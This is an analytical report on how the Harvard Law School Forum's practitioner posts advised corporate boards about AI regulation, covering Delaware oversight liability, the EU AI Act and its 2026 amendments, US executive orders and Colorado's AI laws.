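# Harvard Law School Forum guidance on AI regulation for corporate boards

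## The Forum, its authors and the directors' duty of oversight

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (the Forum) is an online publication on corporate governance and financial regulation. Law firms, consultancies and investor advisers use it to tell company directors what new rules and court rulings mean for them. They have written there about artificial intelligence since at least April 2022, when the Forum published *AI Oversight Is Becoming a Board Issue*. The main rules they discuss are the European Union's AI Act, the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, the Colorado AI Act, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All four address organisations and none places a duty on individual directors, so the guidance relies on Delaware state law to explain why a board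 should care.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, founded the Forum in 2006, and three Harvard programs sponsor it. According to *About the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance*, more than 5,000 people have contributed over 10,000 posts, and more than 800 law review articles and regulatory documents cite them. The editors solicit most posts but accept unsolicited ones. The sponsoring programs take no positions, attribute each view to its author alone, and warn that no post is legal advice.

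A typical practitioner post begins as a memorandum that a firm sends to its clients. The Forum reprints or adapts it under a short editor's note that names the authors, their firm and the original memorandum, and files it under "Practitioner Publications". The Forum uses this label loosely and has also applied it to a statement by a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Academic pieces, such as an op-ed by the Harvard professor Mark Roe, carry the same kind of note, so a scholar's argument and a firm's client alert can look much alike.

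The Forum says that editors select its posts and describes no peer review, and errors get through. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a Forum post by Yim, Cohen and colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank, dates the ruling a day late and attributes two earlier plane crashes to alleged manufacturing defects. A memorandum from the law firm Debevoise, *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), correctly attributes those crashes to software design and engineering. The errors are small, but a peer reviewer would probably have caught them.

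The authors also have a commercial interest, because law firms that tell boards to assess their AI risks and write AI policies do that work for a fee. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a memorandum by Larkin, Bookout and Bannon of the firm Skadden, carries a notice that state law treats it as advertising. The Forum is not wholly independent of its contributors either. Philip Richter, one of the lawyers behind Fried Frank's Boeing memorandum, appears in a Forum list of the advisory board of the Program on Corporate Governance, one of the three sponsors. None of this makes the legal analysis wrong, and a firm that misstates the law to its clients suffers for it. But these interests give authors a reason to describe the risk as serious and the remedy as one that outside advisers can supply.

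### How a company's breach becomes a claim against its directors

A regulator that finds a breach of an AI law fines the company. Under Delaware law, directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and for the company's benefit. Delaware law matters because two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

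If the directors' failings led to the breach, the company may have a claim against them for its loss. Boards rarely sue their own members, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile because a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Showing futility requires specific facts, which shareholders usually get by demanding minutes and board papers under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. Most unsuccessful oversight suits fail at this stage, before anyone testifies.

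The directors' duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision about the health-care company Caremark by Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports legal risks to the board, and they must act on its warnings. Chancellor William Allen, who wrote the decision, called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, as quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the form of the claim in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, sets out the two ways a board can fail. The board may never put any reporting system or controls in place, or it may consciously fail to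 monitor the system it has and so miss or ignore warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Either way the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stresses. Vice Chancellor Will (2024) applied this standard in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*. The credit-reporting company TransUnion had agreed with a federal regulator in 2017 to change its advertising. The regulator later objected that a header was less than double the size of the surrounding text, that a disclosure departed from the suggested wording, and that one offer lacked a consent box. Shareholders argued that the board knew of the disagreement and had therefore chosen to break the law for profit. Will dismissed the suit, writing, "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith." The case is probably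 a closer guide to AI regulation than the better-known cases about disasters, because a company under a new AI statute is likely to disagree with its regulator about what the statute requires well before any catastrophe.

For two decades judges dismissed nearly every such claim at the start. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about a listeria outbreak at the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production everywhere and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the opinion (reprinted by ACC, the association of in-house lawyers, 2022). The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company and held that it was not enough for managers to discuss general operations with the board. Since then courts have expected the board itself to monitor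 mission-critical risks, but they have given no exact test for identifying them. The Safra Center essay infers from the cases that the clearest example is a legal requirement at the core of the business, where non-compliance could impair the company's ability to trade.

More claims survived after that, and some led to large settlements. Bloomberg Law reports one of $111 million over suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora and another of $190 million at Meta after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The court ultimately dismissed the case, but its holding on officers still stands and covers the executives whom companies now put in charge of AI.

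### What a 2024 post told directors about their duty

In September 2024, Tara Giunta and Lex Suvanto applied this law to AI in *Board Oversight of AI*. Giunta is a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings, and Suvanto runs Edelman Smithfield, a communications consultancy. Their post contains a summary of the EU Act, a forecast about the executive order, a checklist and an old rule of conduct for boards, "Noses In, Fingers Out". Under this rule, directors should stay informed about the company's main risks and ask searching questions about them, but leave the running of the company to its managers. Giunta and Suvanto argue that AI makes the rule harder to follow because it spreads through so many functions that a board has to look into it in detail to understand the risk, and because directors who know little about the technology may either engage too weakly or start doing the managers' job.

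The rule is a good reading of the duty of oversight, but directors who stay out of management still cannot let managers decide what the board hears. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, describes a September 2025 ruling on the drug maker Teligent in which a claim that the board had no reporting system survived dismissal because managers had decided what the board heard.

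In the post, Giunta and Suvanto mistakenly derive the duty of oversight from the duty of care. Chancellor Allen framed it roughly that way in 1996, but *Stone v. Ritter* placed it under the duty of loyalty ten years later, and a footnote in the post itself describes Blue Bell's failure as a breach of loyalty. The distinction affects directors' personal liability. Delaware lets a company's charter release directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, as most large companies' charters do, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who relied on the post could therefore wrongly conclude that mere carelessness about AI might lead to an oversight judgment, and that the charter would protect them from damages if it did.

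The post also cites *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a suit over the cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. The court acknowledged that cybersecurity is mission-critical for online software companies, and Giunta and Suvanto reason that AI is "no different". But the court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not adequately pleaded bad faith, and it declined to decide how far the duty of oversight covers cybersecurity risks in general. The post gives this outcome only in a footnote.

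The open question bears directly on AI. Companies have legal obligations on food safety and airworthiness, but they can lose heavily from a hack or a model's bad predictions without breaking any law. The Safra Center essay treats some risks of this kind as mission-critical, citing the SolarWinds case, though it acknowledges that one may have to "envision an extreme hypothetical". A binding AI statute removes much of the doubt where it applies, because an AI failure can then also be a compliance failure, and the duty to oversee compliance is firmly established.

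### The Boeing dismissal of August 2026

Boeing has faced this claim twice. After its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a court let the first suit proceed because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. The suit settled for $237.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026). According to Debevoise, the reforms described in the settlement include creating an Aerospace Safety Committee and putting safety on the agenda of every board meeting.

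Then, on 5 January 2024, a door plug (the panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had taken out its four bolts to reach defective rivets, and had neither put the bolts back nor recorded their removal. A later Federal Aviation Administration audit listed 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules, and shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers.

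The plaintiffs could hardly deny that the board had a reporting system, so they argued that it had ignored the warnings it received. They filled 95 pages with such warnings, drawn from the board's own papers. They also argued that the board had put profit before the law by approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. On 13 August 2026 Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the whole case. She held that a report is a red flag only if it reaches the directors, points so clearly to illegality or serious harm to the company that they must see the need to act, and closely matches the harm that follows. For a claim to succeed, she held, the directors must also have consciously ignored the red flag.

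Boeing's reports did not meet that test. They covered inexperienced workers, defects in the supply chain and a years-long failure to follow the rules on "stamping", the process for certifying that a manufacturing step is complete. They also covered what management was doing about these problems. Zurn saw this as a working system and thought the plaintiffs' theory threatened to turn "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The evidence she highlighted helped to defeat the shareholders' case. Jim Beha, a lawyer at Baker Botts, pointed out to Bloomberg Law that all of it came from their own demand for records.

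Zurn also separated business risk from legal compliance. Decisions about how fast to build aircraft and how to manage a known weakness are business judgments, and a court will not second-guess them if they were made honestly, even if they turn out badly. Directors have no such latitude to disobey what Larkin and colleagues call black-and-white legal obligations. The distinction is harder to apply when a company is already in breach and working to fix it. Yim and colleagues read the ruling as treating the board's response to known breaches as a business judgment, provided the board has not decided to break the law. They compare it with a 2025 decision in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a claim proceed over allegations that Regions Bank's directors allowed an illegal practice to continue for a year and a half while the bank planned how to replace the revenue. A board under an AI statute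 therefore seems able to defend slow, well-documented repairs, but not a decision to stay in breach because it is profitable.

The Forum published two posts on the ruling. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues say its significance extends "well beyond this particular case". Their post discloses that their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represents Boeing and the individual defendants. Yim and colleagues also think the court has returned to a narrower view of liability, but they emphasize facts specific to Boeing: the board had spent years overhauling safety, no evidence showed a deliberate choice not to comply, and the blowout caused only minor injuries. The Sullivan & Cromwell post leaves out Regions Bank, the decision a cautious director would most want to know about.

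### The Blue Bell trial and the missing AI case

The 2019 *Marchand* ruling only allowed the Blue Bell case to go ahead. The trial, which ran from 24 February 2026 to late March, was the first oversight trial to finish; a trial of the Meta claims in July 2025 had ended in the settlement on its second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a real reporting system.

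Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook pressed that point in closing arguments on 28 July. He asked whether a system of "loose, unwritten expectations", which let managers choose what to report about food safety, could satisfy the duty. Counsel for the directors replied that food-safety information had reached the board, and that even a total failure of oversight creates liability only if the directors knew they were failing. Bloomberg Law said a ruling might come later in the year, but none had appeared by early December. Beha doubts the ruling will add much, since any board that discusses safety risk at all has already done more than Blue Bell's allegedly did. The ruling could still show what evidence proves bad faith at trial, since judges have so far mostly assessed allegations.

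Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found no Delaware ruling as of May 2026 on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, and no later one is known. The nearest cases were decided on other issues. Law360 (2024) reported the dismissal of a suit that accused a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI, because the shareholder had not shown that a demand on the board would be futile. A ruling by McCormick, the subject of Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), concerned false claims to investors about what a company's AI could do.

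AI systems often work as black boxes, as Bongiorno and colleagues observe, and a company may be unable to tell which inputs decided an outcome or why a model behaved as it did. This makes monitoring harder, but in an oversight case it may also protect directors under a bad-faith test, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning that nobody could give them. It would give much less protection to a board that had never asked for reports on the system.

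## What boards were told about the EU AI Act, and what it now requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding ones. American directors need to know about the Act because it covers many businesses with no office in Europe.

### Which companies and systems the Act covers

Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers a company outside the EU that uses an AI system whose output is intended for use in the EU. An American company whose software in Ohio ranks applicants for a job in Paris would therefore probably come under the Act, even if it sells no AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that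 the 2026 amendments did not change these rules.

Lawyers usually divide AI systems under the Act into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work or scoring people on their social behaviour.
- **High risk.** Article 6 covers two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI safety component in one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.
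- **Limited risk.** Article 50 requires disclosure, for example that a customer is talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and everything else carry almost no duties.

### Providers, deployers and fines

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name (Article 3(3)). A deployer uses a system in its work (Article 3(4)). Most companies whose boards read the Forum are probably deployers of systems they bought. But a company that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both provider and deployer, and under Article 25 a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system or substantially modifies it.

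Most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems fall on providers. Article 16, quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, first makes them responsible for a system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements. These requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers must also have a quality management system (Article 17), put the AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it (Article 43), and monitor its performance afterwards (Article 72).

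Deployers' duties are lighter and mostly concern daily operation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, check that any input data it controls are suitable, and keep logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Under the Act, these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could cause a serious incident even if it injures nobody.

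Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each stated as a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the ceiling for banned practices, Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives the ceiling for most other breaches, and The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* gives the ceiling for misleading information. The last column shows the ceilings for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

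| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum at €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
| High-risk duties and most others | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €20 million |

In the first two rows, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. These are maximums, and national authorities may issue a warning instead. Under a separate regime, the Commission itself can fine developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many other products run, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

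### What the 2024 post told directors

Giunta and Suvanto's 2024 post gave directors a short and largely accurate summary. They explained that the Act applied to providers outside the EU, set out the four levels of risk, listed the main duties of providers of high-risk systems, and warned that the bans would apply from February 2025. They described the rules on AI as minimal standards and "a starting point, not an endpoint".

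The summary was weakest on deployers. It did not list their separate duties or mention that the Act can cover a non-EU company if its system's output is used in the EU. The board of a bank or retailer that buys its AI from a vendor could easily have concluded that the law was mainly the vendor's problem. The main text also gave no figures for fines, which a board would need to judge how much the Act matters to the company. It stated that minimal-risk systems carried no mandatory requirements, although Article 4 required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI to use it in an informed way. This AI literacy duty took effect on the same day as the bans.

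Giunta and Suvanto ended their post with five recommendations for boards facing AI risk in general. Directors should understand the company's most critical AI systems, including their data and risks. They should review AI risk periodically and put a manager in charge of compliance. They should know which laws apply and have a structure for reporting on them, which might include an ethics committee or a chief AI officer. The board should hear promptly about significant incidents, and the company should train people and track who has completed the training. Several of these steps would help a deployer meet Articles 4 and 26, but Giunta and Suvanto presented them as good governance and did not connect them to either article, so a director could not have told from the post which steps the law would require.

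### Whether the Act changes the work of directors

The Act places its duties on "operators", which Article 3(8) defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Directors are not on the list. An individual can be a provider or deployer, but a director who approves the company's use of a system does not become its deployer, because it is the company that uses the system. Articles 26 and 17 come closest to assigning work inside a company. Article 26 requires human overseers for high-risk systems, and Article 17 requires a provider to set out the responsibilities of management and staff. Neither article sets duties for the board, and Article 26(3) expressly preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it arranges human oversight.

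Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, argues that the Act changes corporate jobs all the same. Passador, who teaches corporate law at Bocconi University in Milan, starts from the gap just described: the Act prescribes what a company must do but not who in the company must do it. It treats the company as a single actor, whereas in practice several departments share the work, each with its own expertise and its own exposure to blame. Somebody has to divide the duties among them, and Passador expects most of the work to fall to three groups whom commentary on the Act tends to overlook:

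- **Board secretaries** would put AI on the board's agenda, arrange quarterly briefings and make sure that warnings reach directors.
- **Compliance officers** would run the risk assessments, check the technical documentation and deal with regulators.
- **In-house lawyers** would write warranties and indemnities into contracts with AI vendors. They would also manage conflicts between EU transparency rules and US trade-secret law, and watch for disclosures in Europe that could prompt lawsuits in America.

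Passador compares the Act to directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law. The Act requires companies to manage risk continuously and keep records of it, much as Delaware requires a board to have a reporting system. On this view, a board that neglects the Act risks a shareholder suit at home as well as a fine in Europe.

The practical part of this argument is convincing, because a company cannot keep logs or report incidents unless it gives someone the job, and those records may later show what the board knew. The legal part is weaker. Passador concedes that the Act assigns no statutory duties to compliance officers, secretaries or lawyers, and that regulation has long worked this way, but wrongly concludes that officers' compliance obligations "are being formalized by statute". A compliance officer's responsibility for Article 26 would come from the company's decision to assign it and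 from employment and corporate law.

Passador also takes the parallel with Delaware too far by reading the Act to mean that AI compliance is a mission-critical risk. The Act grades systems by the danger they pose to people, while Delaware courts ask how central a risk is to the company's business. A tool that screens job applicants is high-risk in the EU whether a recruitment agency or a cement maker uses it, but only the agency's board is likely to conclude that its business depends on the tool.

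Passador also confuses the duties of providers and deployers. The paper says that a listed company must, as a deployer, ensure that its high-risk systems undergo conformity assessments, although one of its own footnotes correctly assigns that task to providers. It also extends the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect people's rights, to any company whose high-risk AI could significantly affect individuals. Article 27 requires this assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. A board that followed the paper literally would pay for work the law does not require.

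### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2025 Passador thought the EU would probably postpone parts of the Act, and it has since done so. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties by 16 months for systems in the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The delay covers deployers' duties under Article 26 as well as providers' duties.

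| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans (Article 5) and the AI literacy duty (Article 4) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties (Article 50), and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 |
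| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

The date for general-purpose models matters mainly to the few companies that develop them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes rules that require developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission of these models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Developers had a year to comply before the Commission could take action against them.

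The EU kept the AI literacy duty but softened it. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff are AI-literate. Under the new Article 4, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. A company should be able to comply by training the people who use its AI systems, with some regard to what they already know and whom the systems affect.

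The new ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to make such material, or one that will foreseeably and repeatably produce it because the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. A company that makes advertisements with a poorly safeguarded image generator is therefore not in breach, but a company that offers the same generator to the public under its own name may be, and would face the highest tier of fines.

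Article 111(2), a less prominent rule, may matter more to boards than the new dates. It exempts a high-risk system placed on the market before its duties begin, until the system's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same model, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool after December 2027 without taking on the duties in Article 26, though the exemption may not last long if the vendor regularly redesigns its software.

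### Preparing now or waiting for the standards

The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, has advised boards against relaxing. Bernhardt (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Moved, but Board Duties Didn’t*, writes that most boards have taken the postponement as a reprieve. The article's key points, which an AI system drafted and the association's editors reviewed, describe the extra months as "not a reprieve" but time to close gaps before regulators intervene. They suggest starting by giving each consequential AI system a named owner and recording its approval. Bernhardt advises boards for a living, so the same caution about commercial interest applies here as to law firms on the Forum.

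The best case for waiting comes from the EU's own reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were official guidance and the national enforcement authorities. The EU concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. A provider that designs its documentation and testing now may have to redo them when the standards appear. Some of the work may be unnecessary, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product-safety law already gives equal protection and the Act's duties can be reduced. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due a month later. The EU has also moved the deadline once, and a board might reasonably suspect it could do so again.

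This argument is much stronger for providers than for deployers. A provider of a high-risk system has good reason to delay expensive technical work that depends on the standards, but little reason to wait past the middle of 2027, when only a few months would remain. A deployer does not need a technical standard to identify the high-risk systems it uses, put someone in charge of each, or ask vendors whether they plan to comply. Those steps are cheap and would still be useful if the date moved again. They also help with duties that already apply, since a company that does not know what AI it uses cannot be sure that none of it is banned.

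Bernhardt's title is also legally misleading. The Act never gave boards duties, and a company cannot breach high-risk rules that do not yet apply to it. Under the Delaware decisions on oversight, directors who considered the new dates and chose to wait for the standards would probably be making an ordinary business judgment, and minutes recording their reasons would help them defend it. Directors who did not examine the bans or the disclosure rules because they had heard that the Act was postponed would be in a weaker position.

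## The 2023 US executive order and the Colorado AI Act, both since withdrawn

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. A narrower Colorado law and a large body of older law now apply instead. The EU, by contrast, only postponed its most demanding AI rules.

### Order 14110 and the "cornerstone" forecast

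President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to nearly 20,000 words, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* accordingly classes this one as applying mainly to government. Giunta and Suvanto told directors that NIST was to develop standards and tests for the safety of AI systems, other departments would apply them to critical infrastructure, and the Department of Commerce would write guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

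A February 2024 memorandum to boards from Skadden lists three duties that the order placed on companies. Developers of large models that could seriously threaten security or public health had to report to Commerce on their training and on "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and size. American cloud providers had to identify foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Skadden describes all three duties as applying from the outset, but the cloud duty depended on rules that Commerce still had to write. Biden told Congress in a message (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) that he had authorised the department to issue them.

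Section 4.2(b) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a high reporting threshold. Until Commerce chose its own figures, the order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which would need about twelve days at full capacity to train a model of 10^26 operations. Probably only a handful of developers would ever have had to report, and a bank that bought a chatbot from one of them did not have to.

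Skadden's advice to everyone else was therefore general. Boards should have a process for regularly assessing how AI rules around the world affect the company, make someone accountable, keep AI policies and training current, and put AI on the regular agenda if it is material to the business. Skadden noted that the executive order had no specific penalties. It argued more convincingly that the order would have indirect effects. Companies selling AI to the government could expect contract terms on testing, and banks could expect a Treasury report on best practices for managing AI-related cyber risks.

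Seven months later, in September 2024, Giunta and Suvanto told directors that the order and the actions following it "are expected to be the cornerstone of the federal regulatory approach", without saying who expected this. They acknowledged that the work was for now confined to the executive branch, and thought it might prompt Congress to legislate. They did not warn that the next president could cancel the order with a signature, although the election was two months away and the Republican platform had promised to do so. Trump revoked it through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, four months after their forecast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Skadden's advice held up better, mainly because little of it depended on the order.

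### Three orders from President Trump

On 23 January 2025 Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, in *AI*, a Skadden briefing, explained that the review did not automatically repeal the agencies' work. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy, and many of Biden's aims, such as promoting competition and American leadership, seemed compatible with it. Companies that had based their compliance on an agency's guidance had to check whether it was still in force.

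The White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 December 2025, targeted state AI laws. Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to identify laws to refer to a federal task force. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". A president cannot repeal a state law, and only Congress or a court can displace one. The order's practical threat to the states was therefore litigation, which Colorado was the first to face.

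A third order, issued on 2 June 2026, again addressed the most advanced models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which the government may get access to a model for up to 30 days, and suggests that developers allow for this when setting release dates. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licensing and that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Skadden also advises critical infrastructure companies to watch for new federal cybersecurity guidance, the part most likely to concern a board outside the AI industry.

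### What the 2024 Colorado Act would have required

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, would have mattered far more to an ordinary employer or lender than Biden's order did. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but Giunta and Suvanto do not discuss it in the main text of their post, published that September.

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions that materially affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour a protected group. A company that took this care would not have been in breach merely because its system produced a biased result.

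The Colorado act required a deployer to have a risk-management policy and programme and to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) lists what an assessment had to contain, including the system's intended uses, its foreseeable risks of discrimination, the data it processed, its known limitations and the plans for monitoring it. A deployer that met these requirements gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to rebut.

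The Act also gave legal weight to the AI RMF, NIST's voluntary guide. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. This defence gave boards a legal reason to adopt a framework that no federal law required.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

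Polis had doubts about the Act when he signed it and warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, and instead postponed it to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

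Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the Act violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls the intervention the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 order. The free-speech argument probably fits a chatbot better than a tool that ranks job applicants, because states have regulated hiring decisions for decades.

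No court has ruled on it. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined a motion to pause the case, and on 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred him from enforcing the Act. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect.

### The replacement, duty by duty

SB 26-189 governs "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce outputs that make, guide or assist decisions about people. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision.

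| Subject | 2024 Act (repealed) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make the decision or are a substantial factor in it | Any covered technology whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Decisions | Education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care, government services and legal services | The same, without legal services |
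| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, limits and data, plus discrimination risks and data governance | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions and notice of major updates |
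| Notice before use | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision and any right to opt out of profiling | Notice that the technology is in use and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
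| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to cure (until 2030) |

The new law requires much less of companies but covers more kinds of software. Arnold & Porter warn that it can cover conventional scoring tools that aren't marketed as AI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it also has no exemption for small companies or nonprofits. The law generally treats insurers that follow Colorado's own insurance rules on algorithms as compliant, and it largely exempts health-care organizations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA.

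Human review is probably the hardest duty to meet. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence without simply deferring to the software. People can correct incorrect information about themselves but not the system's scores or predictions. An "adverse outcome" includes worse terms as well as refusal, so a lender might owe an explanation to a borrower who was offered a loan at an interest rate they couldn't afford.

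Vendor contracts also need attention because, in discrimination suits, the law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault and voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own discrimination. A company can therefore no longer rely on its supplier to absorb that risk. Violations of the Act itself can cost up to $20,000 each.

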